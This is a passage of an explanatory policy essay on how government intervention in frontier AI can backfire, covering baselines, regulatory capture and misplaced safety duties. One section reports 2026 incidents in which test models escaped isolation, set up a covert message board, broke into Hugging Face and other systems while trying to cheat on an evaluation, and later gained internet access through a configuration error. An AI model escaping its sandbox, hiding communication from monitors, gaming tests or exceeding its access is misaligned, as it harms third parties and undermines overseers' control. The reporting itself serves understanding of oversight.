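# When government intervention in frontier AI development makes outcomes worse than the default

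## What the default is, and what it means to do worse

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats them as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve as the base for many applications. Its examples from March 2025 came from eight developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. A frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms are building them.

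A government that wants to change the course of frontier AI therefore has to deal with only a handful of companies. That makes intervention easier than in most industries, but it also makes mistakes larger, because a rule that pushes five firms the wrong way affects most of a country's frontier development.

An intervention, in this context, is any government act that changes how firms develop frontier AI. The main forms, roughly from mild to drastic, are these:

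- A disclosure duty makes developers publish information about their models and safety practices, or report serious incidents.
- An audit sends someone from outside the company to check its safety claims.
- A licence makes a regulator's permission the condition for training or releasing a model.
- A cap or pause limits how large or capable models may become, or stops training for a time.
- An export control keeps advanced chips, or the means of making them, away from another country.
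- A treaty binds several governments to the same limits.
- A takeover puts development under the government's own direction.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* sorts such measures by timing. Licences and compulsory testing apply before a harm occurs, and incident reports come after it. Liability also applies afterwards, but the threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour in advance. Acting early suits irreversible harms, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, and they may well make the rule too broad for a technology with so many uses. Waiting lets them learn from real cases, but people are injured in the early ones.

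### Backfire as a comparison

To say that a policy makes things worse is to compare two futures, only one of which will ever happen. Let $T$ be the outcome that lawmakers want to improve, scored so that higher is better. The effect of the policy is then

$$\Delta = E[T \mid \text{policy as carried out}] - E[T \mid \text{default}]$$

where $E$ is the expected value, an average over the ways events could go, weighted by how likely each is. The default is what would happen without the intervention in question, including existing law, company policy and later government action. A policy backfires when $\Delta$ is negative.

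We should judge an intervention as carried out, which may differ from the law on paper. A licensing law may be designed around expert inspectors and a clear test, but in practice it would have the staff its agency manages to hire, the amendments the legislature adopted, and perhaps some regulatory capture, meaning that the industry has bent the rules to its own benefit. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour a form of regulation, say that government is short of technical expertise in this field. We should describe the default just as realistically, without assuming that companies always keep their promises.

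People use "worse" for at least three different results. A policy may fail, so that $\Delta$ is about zero, as when a legislature orders developers to publish safety plans that they already publish. It may reduce the risk it targets, so that $\Delta$ is positive, but leave the country worse off overall. For example, a testing rule may slightly lower the chance of misuse but delay useful medical tools for years. Or a policy may raise the risk it targets. The Institute for Law & AI gives an example from outside frontier AI. A state that restricts automated decisions because they are biased may send those decisions back to human officials, and if the officials are more biased, the law increases the bias it was meant to reduce.

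A rule backfires in the strict sense only if it increases risk. Evidence that a rule is expensive or useless does not show that it makes anyone less safe. Someone who claims that a rule backfires has to explain how it increases risk.

### Three baselines

Much disagreement about particular laws turns out to be disagreement about the second term, the default. Three candidates are in common use.

The default could mean any of three things. The first is a world with no rules at all, which is easy to imagine and makes almost any proposal look good. The second is today's mix of law and company policy, held fixed. The third is the likely future without the proposed policy, in which companies change their practices, courts decide cases and legislatures pass other laws, possibly in a hurry after a disaster.

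Suppose, with invented figures, that a government requires a licence for frontier training runs, and we judge the policy by the chance of a catastrophic AI accident over ten years. That chance is 12 percent with no rules and 8 percent if today's mix stays as it is. The licence as carried out gives 9 percent, because the regulator has few experts and companies move good safety staff from research to paperwork. In the likely future, there is an even chance that today's mix persists or that a smaller disaster leads to a hurried, clumsy law that leaves the risk at 14 percent, so the average risk is 11 percent. If the later law is careful and lowers the risk to 4 percent, the average is 6 percent.

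| Baseline | Risk without the licence | Risk with the licence | Verdict on the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 12% | 9% | Helps |
| Today's mix, frozen | 8% | 9% | Backfires |
| Likely future, with a possible hurried law | 11% | 9% | Helps |
| Likely future, with a possible careful law | 6% | 9% | Backfires |

The licence is the same in every row, but whether it turns out better or worse than the default changes three times. The last change comes only from a different guess about how legislators behave after an accident.

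The likely future is the right baseline for a decision, because it is what the country gives up or escapes by acting. It is also the hardest baseline to estimate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI moves at a lightning pace while legislation moves very slowly, and that more aggressive regulation might become necessary later. If he is right about the speed of legislatures, today's mix will last longer than reformers hope, and the next big law is more likely to arrive after something has gone wrong. A law passed in haste need not be a bad one, though, so the hurried row of the table needs its own evidence.

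### The default in late 2026

The default in the United States now includes some AI rules. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the Institute for Law & AI's count. Two of these laws, California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (signed that December), deal with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and both impose civil penalties on those that don't. At the federal level, the White House and several leading companies have a voluntary accord on self-policing.

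Most of the remaining restraint comes from the companies. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will apply when a model has them. The company largely chooses what the framework contains and whether to change it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month. OpenAI considers its own Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

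An incident in July 2026 made it clearer how much risk remains under these arrangements. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on computers that it meant to keep isolated. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around the isolation, turned an internal software service into a shared message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them to do this, and they were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also got into four other services, which it does not name.

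The timeline is more informative about the default than the hacking is. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it.

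OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that its own customers were unaffected. The episode shows that a firm with a published framework and a security team failed to control its agents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at other companies from the following weeks. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. A Meta model broke into another company during a test. Google reported three break-ins by its Gemini model four months after they happened, following an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

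The default also includes what the companies did next. In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as reasons the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

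In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This time it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company expected to need further pauses, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports. Outside confirmation is limited. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes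 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic followed on 30 November by voluntarily delaying its next model, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models, and that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

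These losses occurred without a legal order, so any estimate of what a compulsory pause would add has to subtract them. A statute that forced OpenAI to stop for 11 days in September would have had almost no additional effect on the company that month.

It is harder to say how far to rely on such restraint. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes these decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and competition. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that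 he also describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and argues that self-regulation is not enough because one firm that ignores the standard could endanger everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate".

Amodei's view is partly self-interested, since a firm that has already slowed down gains if the law makes its competitors slow down too, but it may still be correct. The pauses show that a developer will stop for days or weeks after a public scare, or even without one. They are poor evidence of whether a developer would stop for a year, or whether one that has had no scare and is trying to catch up would stop.

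Company restraint is also hard to separate from government. Politicians were putting pressure on the leading developers throughout these months, as Teknisk Ukeblad notes. Some of the developers' caution may have been an attempt to get ahead of legislation or to shape it. If so, the pauses depend partly on the prospect of a law, and a government that credibly promised never to intervene would get a laxer default than that of late 2026, though nobody has measured how much laxer.

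## Regulatory capture: how it works and how far it reaches in AI

When a developer expects a new law, it can change its own conduct in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, or try to change the law. If it changes the law in a way that harms the public, the result is regulatory capture, which can affect how officials enforce a rule as well as what the rule says. Opponents of AI laws cite capture as a reason to pass fewer of them, while critics of the AI industry cite it as the reason the laws are weak.

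### From Stigler to information capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in a 1971 article, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He attacked the view that governments regulate only to correct market failures. A state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so it can help or hurt almost any industry, and firms therefore have good reason to seek its help. Stigler concluded that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works "primarily for its benefit", though he allowed that governments sometimes impose it on an unwilling industry.

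In Stigler's account, the industry wins even though the public has far more votes. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication on competition and regulation, traces his explanation to Mancur Olson's work on how groups organise. Suppose a rule moves $330 million a year from the American public to five firms. Each firm gains $66 million, and each of roughly 330 million residents loses a dollar. The firms gain enough to justify hiring lobbyists, donating to campaigns and offering retiring officials well-paid jobs, while residents have little reason to spend an evening reading the draft rule to save a dollar. Five firms can also agree on a position much more easily than 330 million people can.

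Frontier AI has the small group of producers that capture theory assumes, but some of the groups with opposing interests are also well organised. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the interests that AI threatens, and treats them as a further problem for a central regulator. A regulator that sided with these interests against AI developers could set rules too strict for the public's good.

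Later writers have qualified Stigler's claim. A ProMarket essayist admires the 1971 article but says it overclaims, citing mainly its line about industry acquiring regulation. Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, insists that it is relevant but offers a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Richard Epstein argues that interest-group politics still thrives but that industry often comes second.

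The economist Bruce Yandle added an account of how such rules win public support. His "bootleggers and Baptists" both want the state to restrict the sale of alcohol, the Baptists because they think drinking is wrong and the bootleggers because they sell more when the legal shops close. A politician can justify the law with the Baptists' reasons while pleasing the bootleggers. This makes the law easier to support, so the two groups together get more regulation than either would alone. In AI, a safety campaigner and a large developer might ask for the same licence. Their motives would not show whether the risk is real or whether the licence is well designed.

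A regulator can also depend on an industry for its facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called one form of this "information capture" in 2010. Participants with money submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage in rulemaking, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a large company can submit more pages than a small charity can afford to answer. Companies can also gain an advantage by withholding information. A regulator trying to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would have needed OpenAI's logs.

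### What a claim of capture has to prove

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad rules that officials write without industry influence, as well as good rules that companies successfully lobby for.

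Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish strong from weak regulatory capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule at all. It is weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefit but the public still gains from having it. Suppose a sound rule would cut the chance of a serious AI accident from 12 percent to 8 percent. If lobbying leaves the risk at 10 percent, the capture is weak, and if it leaves the risk at 13 percent, the capture is strong. Weak capture is a reason to repair the rule or its agency, and only strong capture supports the conclusion that the government should have stayed out.

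Carpenter and Moss also set a standard of proof. An accuser should state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry acted to cause this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly succeeded. A match between a rule and one group's preferences therefore doesn't establish capture, a point for which Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter.

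In AI, the first difficulty in identifying capture is that experts disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. An expert who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about fairness could therefore disagree about whether the same amendment harmed the public.

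### Capture that weakens a rule

Industry can weaken a rule by getting an exemption, having the legislature narrow the definition of covered models, or persuading officials not to enforce it. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that advertisers had been able to target housing ads by race on Facebook because enforcers did not understand what was happening. The expert said that such rules sometimes went unenforced for ten years, and that each year made the lack of enforcement seem more normal.

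Stripping a rule of its substance has little immediate effect. Developers do roughly what they would have done anyway, so the outcome is the default plus some paperwork. The larger danger is false assurance. Hospitals may check a certified model less carefully than an uncertified one, and legislators may think they have dealt with the problem.

In the previous section's licence example, the risk without a licence was 8 percent if today's mix persisted, and averaged 6 percent if a careful law might follow. Suppose the legislature passes an empty rule and is so satisfied with it that it never passes the careful law. The risk then stays at 8 percent, so the rule has raised the expected risk by two percentage points without changing any developer's conduct. If the later law would have been hurried and harmful, the average was 11 percent, and the same empty rule reduces the expected risk by preventing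 that law. A weakened rule that looks harmless when it passes can therefore backfire, but only if it takes the place of something better. Industry can seek that result directly by asking for a weak national law that displaces stricter state ones.

The European Union's AI Act gives industry several ways to exert this kind of influence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act sets broad requirements and leaves the concrete duties to technical standards and codes of practice. Industry has a substantial role in shaping both. Other European product rules also take this approach, but the AI Act relies on it unusually heavily, and AI providers keep considerable discretion over how to interpret their duties.

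Birhane, Angius and colleagues say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that the drafters of the code for general-purpose models, who worked with industry, diluted it at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. If so, policy moved in the direction industry wanted. It is less clear that industry pressure caused the whole change, since drafters may also weaken a voluntary code to get companies to sign it. Meta refused to sign even the final version.

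### Capture that protects incumbents

In Stigler's own model, by contrast, established firms want strict rules because the rules hurt their rivals more. According to Wei and colleagues, this is still what most commentators on AI mean by regulatory capture.

Suppose complying with a rule costs every firm $10 million a year, whatever its size, because each needs the same tests, lawyers and reports.

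| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $200 million | $10 million | 5% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 50% |

The largest firm can easily absorb the cost, while the smallest probably closes or never starts. The largest firm may even profit from the rule. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it recovers its $10 million cost by gaining $50 million in sales from rivals because of the rule, which is a quarter of 1 percent of its revenue. The effect doesn't depend on bad intentions. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman makes the same point about American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010. Both may improve safety on balance, but large firms can bear the fixed costs of compliance more easily, and many small banks have left the market.

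An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said this kind of barrier "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. The economist has a point, since a company that can spend $1 billion on a training run can spend another $10 million, or 1 percent, on compliance. A rule is more likely to keep out a would-be frontier developer through delay. During a year-long licensing process, an incumbent can keep selling its existing models, while a new entrant with nothing on the market has to pay for staff and chips with its investors' money. Fixed costs matter more if a rule also applies to small firms that adapt other companies' models.

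In early 2024, another of the experts thought that developers were not seeking such barriers because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That argument is much weaker now that the leading developers have large sales to protect.

A rule that entrenches incumbents may raise prices and reduce choice, but it backfires in the strict sense only if it also increases risk. That could happen if the excluded firms had safer methods, or if the regulator came to depend so much on three or four companies that it was unwilling to punish them. Entrenchment could also reduce risk, since fewer competitors may mean less pressure to rush. The case for strong capture is most convincing when a rule combines high fixed costs with little real checking, because it then keeps rivals out without improving safety.

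### What studies of AI policy have found

The most careful interview study found that experts feared weak rules much more than strict rules that shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition.

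The experts also said which channels of influence mattered most:

| Channel | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through research funding and university ties | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
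| Status: deference to the expertise or prestige of industry figures | 7 |
| Media capture: influence through news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting is harder to see than lobbying. For example, AI companies tell policymakers that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China. They also publish their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which legislators then treat as the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows far more and can always produce new figures. None of this is necessarily improper, and Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation and technical argument can both be useful.

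Interviews with seventeen experts can show what informed observers believe and how influence is supposed to work, but not how often it works. The interviewers gave each expert a prepared table of channels and asked which were most relevant, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion from their study. The experts spoke before any of the relevant laws were in force, which may be why they said so little about enforcement.

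Birhane and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in 100 news articles, using a list they built of 27 mechanisms in five groups. The mechanisms range from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what a technology can do. Team members had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the European negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none. The largest groups were influence on public debate and "elusion of law", in which companies ignore laws or interpret them to suit themselves. The most common justification, in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

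The total of 249 is less informative than it looks, partly because the frequencies of some mechanisms depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that the team had collected and in 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it oversees, appeared in 24 and 5 percent. The labellers also often disagreed. Two people labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

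The list is also very broad. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without influencing any regulator, and someone who says that a rule will slow innovation may be right. Many of the 249 instances would count, under Wei and colleagues' definition, only as attempts at influence or ordinary lawbreaking, because they include no captured outcome. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show a causal effect on regulation. Their list is most useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

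Tran and colleagues more directly tested one mechanism of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. If this happens, companies' public comments should be full of such information. The team gathered the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed the short, duplicated and mass-produced ones, and used language models to extract the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

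Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 organisations, including firms, charities and universities, accounted for 55 percent of it.

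This is evidence against one simple version of information capture, but it has limits. Wagner is concerned about the volume of material, and the comparison holds length constant, so a 200-page comment would not stand out for its length. The researchers also removed supplementary reports that commenters had attached. A company that has a private meeting scheduled also has less need for a well-sourced public comment. Tran and colleagues could not measure effects on the final rules, because many of the proposals have not led to any regulation.

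Tran and colleagues describe earlier research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. This is a reason for caution in treating any measure of access as evidence of influence.

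### Lobbying and campaign money

The same caution applies to spending. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, senior European Commission members held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. One American trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

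The money has since moved into elections. Birhane and colleagues describe a new super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections but can't give money to candidates. It was formed ahead of the 2026 midterms with the support of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, but he has many other businesses and political interests, so not all of that should count as AI lobbying.

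A super PAC can influence legislators without spending anything in their districts. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that many elected officials took this as a threat against any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator then drops a bill before introducing it, the effect will not appear in any vote or amendment. Spending figures can therefore understate influence as well as overstate it. They show that the industry is trying to influence policy, and in which direction, but evidence of capture must also show that policy changed and that the change is linked to the industry's efforts.

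### When companies support a bill

Some developers have asked for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state would approve private organisations to assess AI developers. An early version would have given developers that passed the assessment a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

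A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives, because several different motives would make support likely. Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that some firms sincerely want to protect public safety. Others may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors need new investment. A company may also support a mild bill to avoid a harsh one, or to look good while a rival behaves badly.

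Support from the leading developers is only weak evidence that an AI bill is captured. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI bill in five is captured, and that these developers would support 90 percent of captured bills and 60 percent of sound ones. Their support for a particular bill would then raise the probability that it is captured from 20 percent to about 27 percent. That is a reason to read the bill closely, but hardly a reason to reject it. Their opposition is also only weak evidence that a bill is sound, because a company may fight a rule that is bad for everyone.

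A bill's text is more informative. In SB 813, the liability defence matters most. If a lenient private assessor can reduce the threat of a lawsuit, a developer may take less care than it would have with no bill, and the capture is strong. Without the defence, lenient assessment would mostly return matters to the default, but with some false assurance. AB 1405 is less obviously useful to a company looking for an easy pass, because its rules of conduct make it harder for auditors to sell one, though much would depend on who enforced the rules.

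The idea behind SB 813 appears earlier in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. It proposes that governments set goals and license private regulators, which then compete to sell their services to AI companies. A government would supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies in some field. The paper acknowledges the risk that these regulators will help their customers cheat on the government's goals. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a market with many overlapping private regulators is less likely to be captured than a single public regulator, but it argues this informally, and its mathematical model leaves capture out. Having more regulators means more people who might expose a corrupt one, but it also gives developers more choice of whom to hire, and regulators could easily end up competing on leniency.

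A bill's drafting history would be more informative still. If a company publicly supports the bill but privately asks for the enforcement clause to be removed, that request is better evidence of what it wants than its public support. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tool

Companies also gain from accusing each other of capture. Some writers use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for cases where an industry group defeats a rule that would bind it by saying that its larger competitors must be behind it. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere. They list statements that seem self-serving, including some by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. Talk of regulatory capture also helped make the deregulation of ride-hailing in Boston seem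 legitimate, according to a 2021 study they cite.

The accusation is sometimes sincere. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more generally against laws that target particular technologies. He reasons that legislatures and agencies are slow and respond to organised interests, and that a badly designed restriction benefits a few large firms while spreading the harm across everyone. Companies like Google and Facebook are therefore likely, in his view, to shape the rules meant for them. He would mostly leave new technologies to general law, such as tort and contract, which courts can apply without a new statute.

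Dickinson's argument explains well why a rule may fail. It doesn't establish that having no new rule is better, because industry also lobbies for that, and on Wei and colleagues' evidence it does so more often. If organised companies tend to get what they want, they may also be responsible for the absence of a law. Wei and colleagues also count courts among the policymakers industry can influence, and a long lawsuit favours the side with more money. A fair comparison has to account for industry influence on both the captured rule and the default, which powerful companies have already helped to shape.

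Both kinds of accusation should meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Someone who says that a licence is a plot by large developers should be able to name the clause at fault, explain how it harms the public, and give some evidence that those developers sought it. Someone who says that industry has gutted a bill should be able to do the same. It also helps to check whether the accuser held the same view before having money at stake.

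### Making capture less likely

The usual remedies start with expertise, because an agency that can run its own tests relies less on what developers tell it. Wei and colleagues recommend full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops technical standards, along with public computing resources and better pay for regulators. Who pays for the expertise also matters. Technology companies have funded positions for technical staff in Congress, and a former staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise in those offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could mean fewer mistakes or more industry influence, and it is difficult to tell which from the outside.

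Governments also tend to lose their AI experts to industry, because the people who write the first AI rules know the officials who will apply them, and companies value that. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had criticised the technology industry. He became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. Making officials wait before they can take such jobs reduces the problem, but it may also deter qualified people from joining the government.

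Developers can also gain influence over regulation by funding research. In ten of the 17 interviews, interviewees named academic capture as an important channel. Developers can fund professors who already agree with them, or lend computing power to projects they find useful, so they rarely need to pay a professor to change her mind. Independent grants and public computing would give other researchers the same chance to do their work. Both would take effect slowly, influencing the next decade's laws more than next year's.

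Disclosing lobbying contacts is cheaper and quicker, but most of the experts doubted it would be enough. One European interviewee thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with lawmakers would help only slightly. Another said that American lobbying and foreign-agent disclosure laws work because the government enforces them strictly. Disclosure could also help researchers. If a legislature published each draft of a bill with a record of meetings and written requests, they could see which changes followed which contacts. That wouldn't prove causation, since the sponsor may have planned the change anyway, but it would supply evidence that interviews and news reports lack. Disclosure is most valuable while officials are still deciding what the bill is about, which is also when the strongest industry groups tend to be most involved.

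A legislature that industry has already captured has little reason to adopt any of these measures. Birhane and colleagues therefore put more weight on outside pressure, including lawsuits, investigative journalism and public campaigns. They cite the 2021 campaign that helped change the American government's position on patent rules for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, but concede that such efforts against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have often fallen short.

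The most specific remedy is for the regulator to choose each developer's auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers. Suppose instead that a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year and would normally keep it for another five years. If the auditor fails the developer's model and loses the client, it gives up $10 million. If there is only a one in ten chance that anyone later discovers it passed an unsafe model, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss, leaving aside conscience and reputation. Few auditing firms could pay that much. When the regulator chooses and pays the auditor, failing a model no longer loses the auditor any income, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it from passing unsafe models.

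A levy still leaves some ties between AI auditors and developers. Auditors go to the same conferences as developers and know the same people, so they may come to see risks in the same way. They may also hope to work for a developer one day. A rule against taking a job with a company soon after auditing it would help, but it would also shrink the regulator's already small pool of qualified auditors.

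## Safety duties placed on the wrong firm

An honest regulator with good auditors can still put a duty on the wrong company. Most AI products come from at least two firms. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream specialist adapts it to one field and sells the result. Researcher Benjamin Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer decides how to train, test and document the model. The medical software company decides how to tune it for clinics, check its summaries and watch for errors.

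The specialist knows how people will use the product and is the last to work on it before they do, so it seems the natural firm to regulate. But a rule for the specialist also changes what the developer can expect the specialist to do. Laufer compares this to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers may then check less carefully, because they know every restaurant must do a final inspection.

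Laufer argues that a rule so mild that the industry already meets it can make products less safe, even if it gives nobody a false sense of safety. This is an exception to the previous section's claim that a rule without substance has little immediate effect on what developers do.

### The model

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this argument as a game between the two firms. *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026.

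The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The developer then invests in the model's performance and safety, and the specialist adds to both. The two firms sell the product and share the revenue. Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case neither earns anything.

Let $p_G$ and $s_G$ be the performance and safety that the general-purpose developer puts in, and let $p_D$ and $s_D$ be what the downstream specialist adds. The finished product has performance $P = p_G + p_D$ and safety $S = s_G + s_D$. In the paper's basic case, the two firms' profits are

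$$U_G = \delta(P + S) - p_G^2 - s_G^2$$

$$U_D = (1 - \delta)(P + S) - p_D^2 - s_D^2$$

Revenue is $P + S$, so buyers pay as much for a unit of safety as for a unit of performance. The developer receives a share $\delta$ of revenue, here one half. The squared terms are costs, so each additional unit of safety costs a firm more than the last. A floor on the developer sets a minimum for $s_G$, while a floor on the specialist sets a minimum for $S$, the safety of the finished product. Any safety the developer has already supplied therefore counts toward the specialist's floor.

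Without rules, an extra unit of safety earns the specialist half a unit of revenue, so it adds safety until the next bit would cost more than that, which happens at 0.25. The developer does the same, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each firm makes a profit of 0.375.

Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.4 and makes only the specialist responsible for meeting it. The product already exceeds this floor, but the rule still makes it less safe. If the developer carries on as before, it earns half of 0.5 from safety and pays 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. If it invests nothing in safety, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.4 alone, and the developer earns half of that, 0.2, at no cost. The developer therefore stops investing in safety. The specialist now adds 0.4 instead of 0.25, but the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

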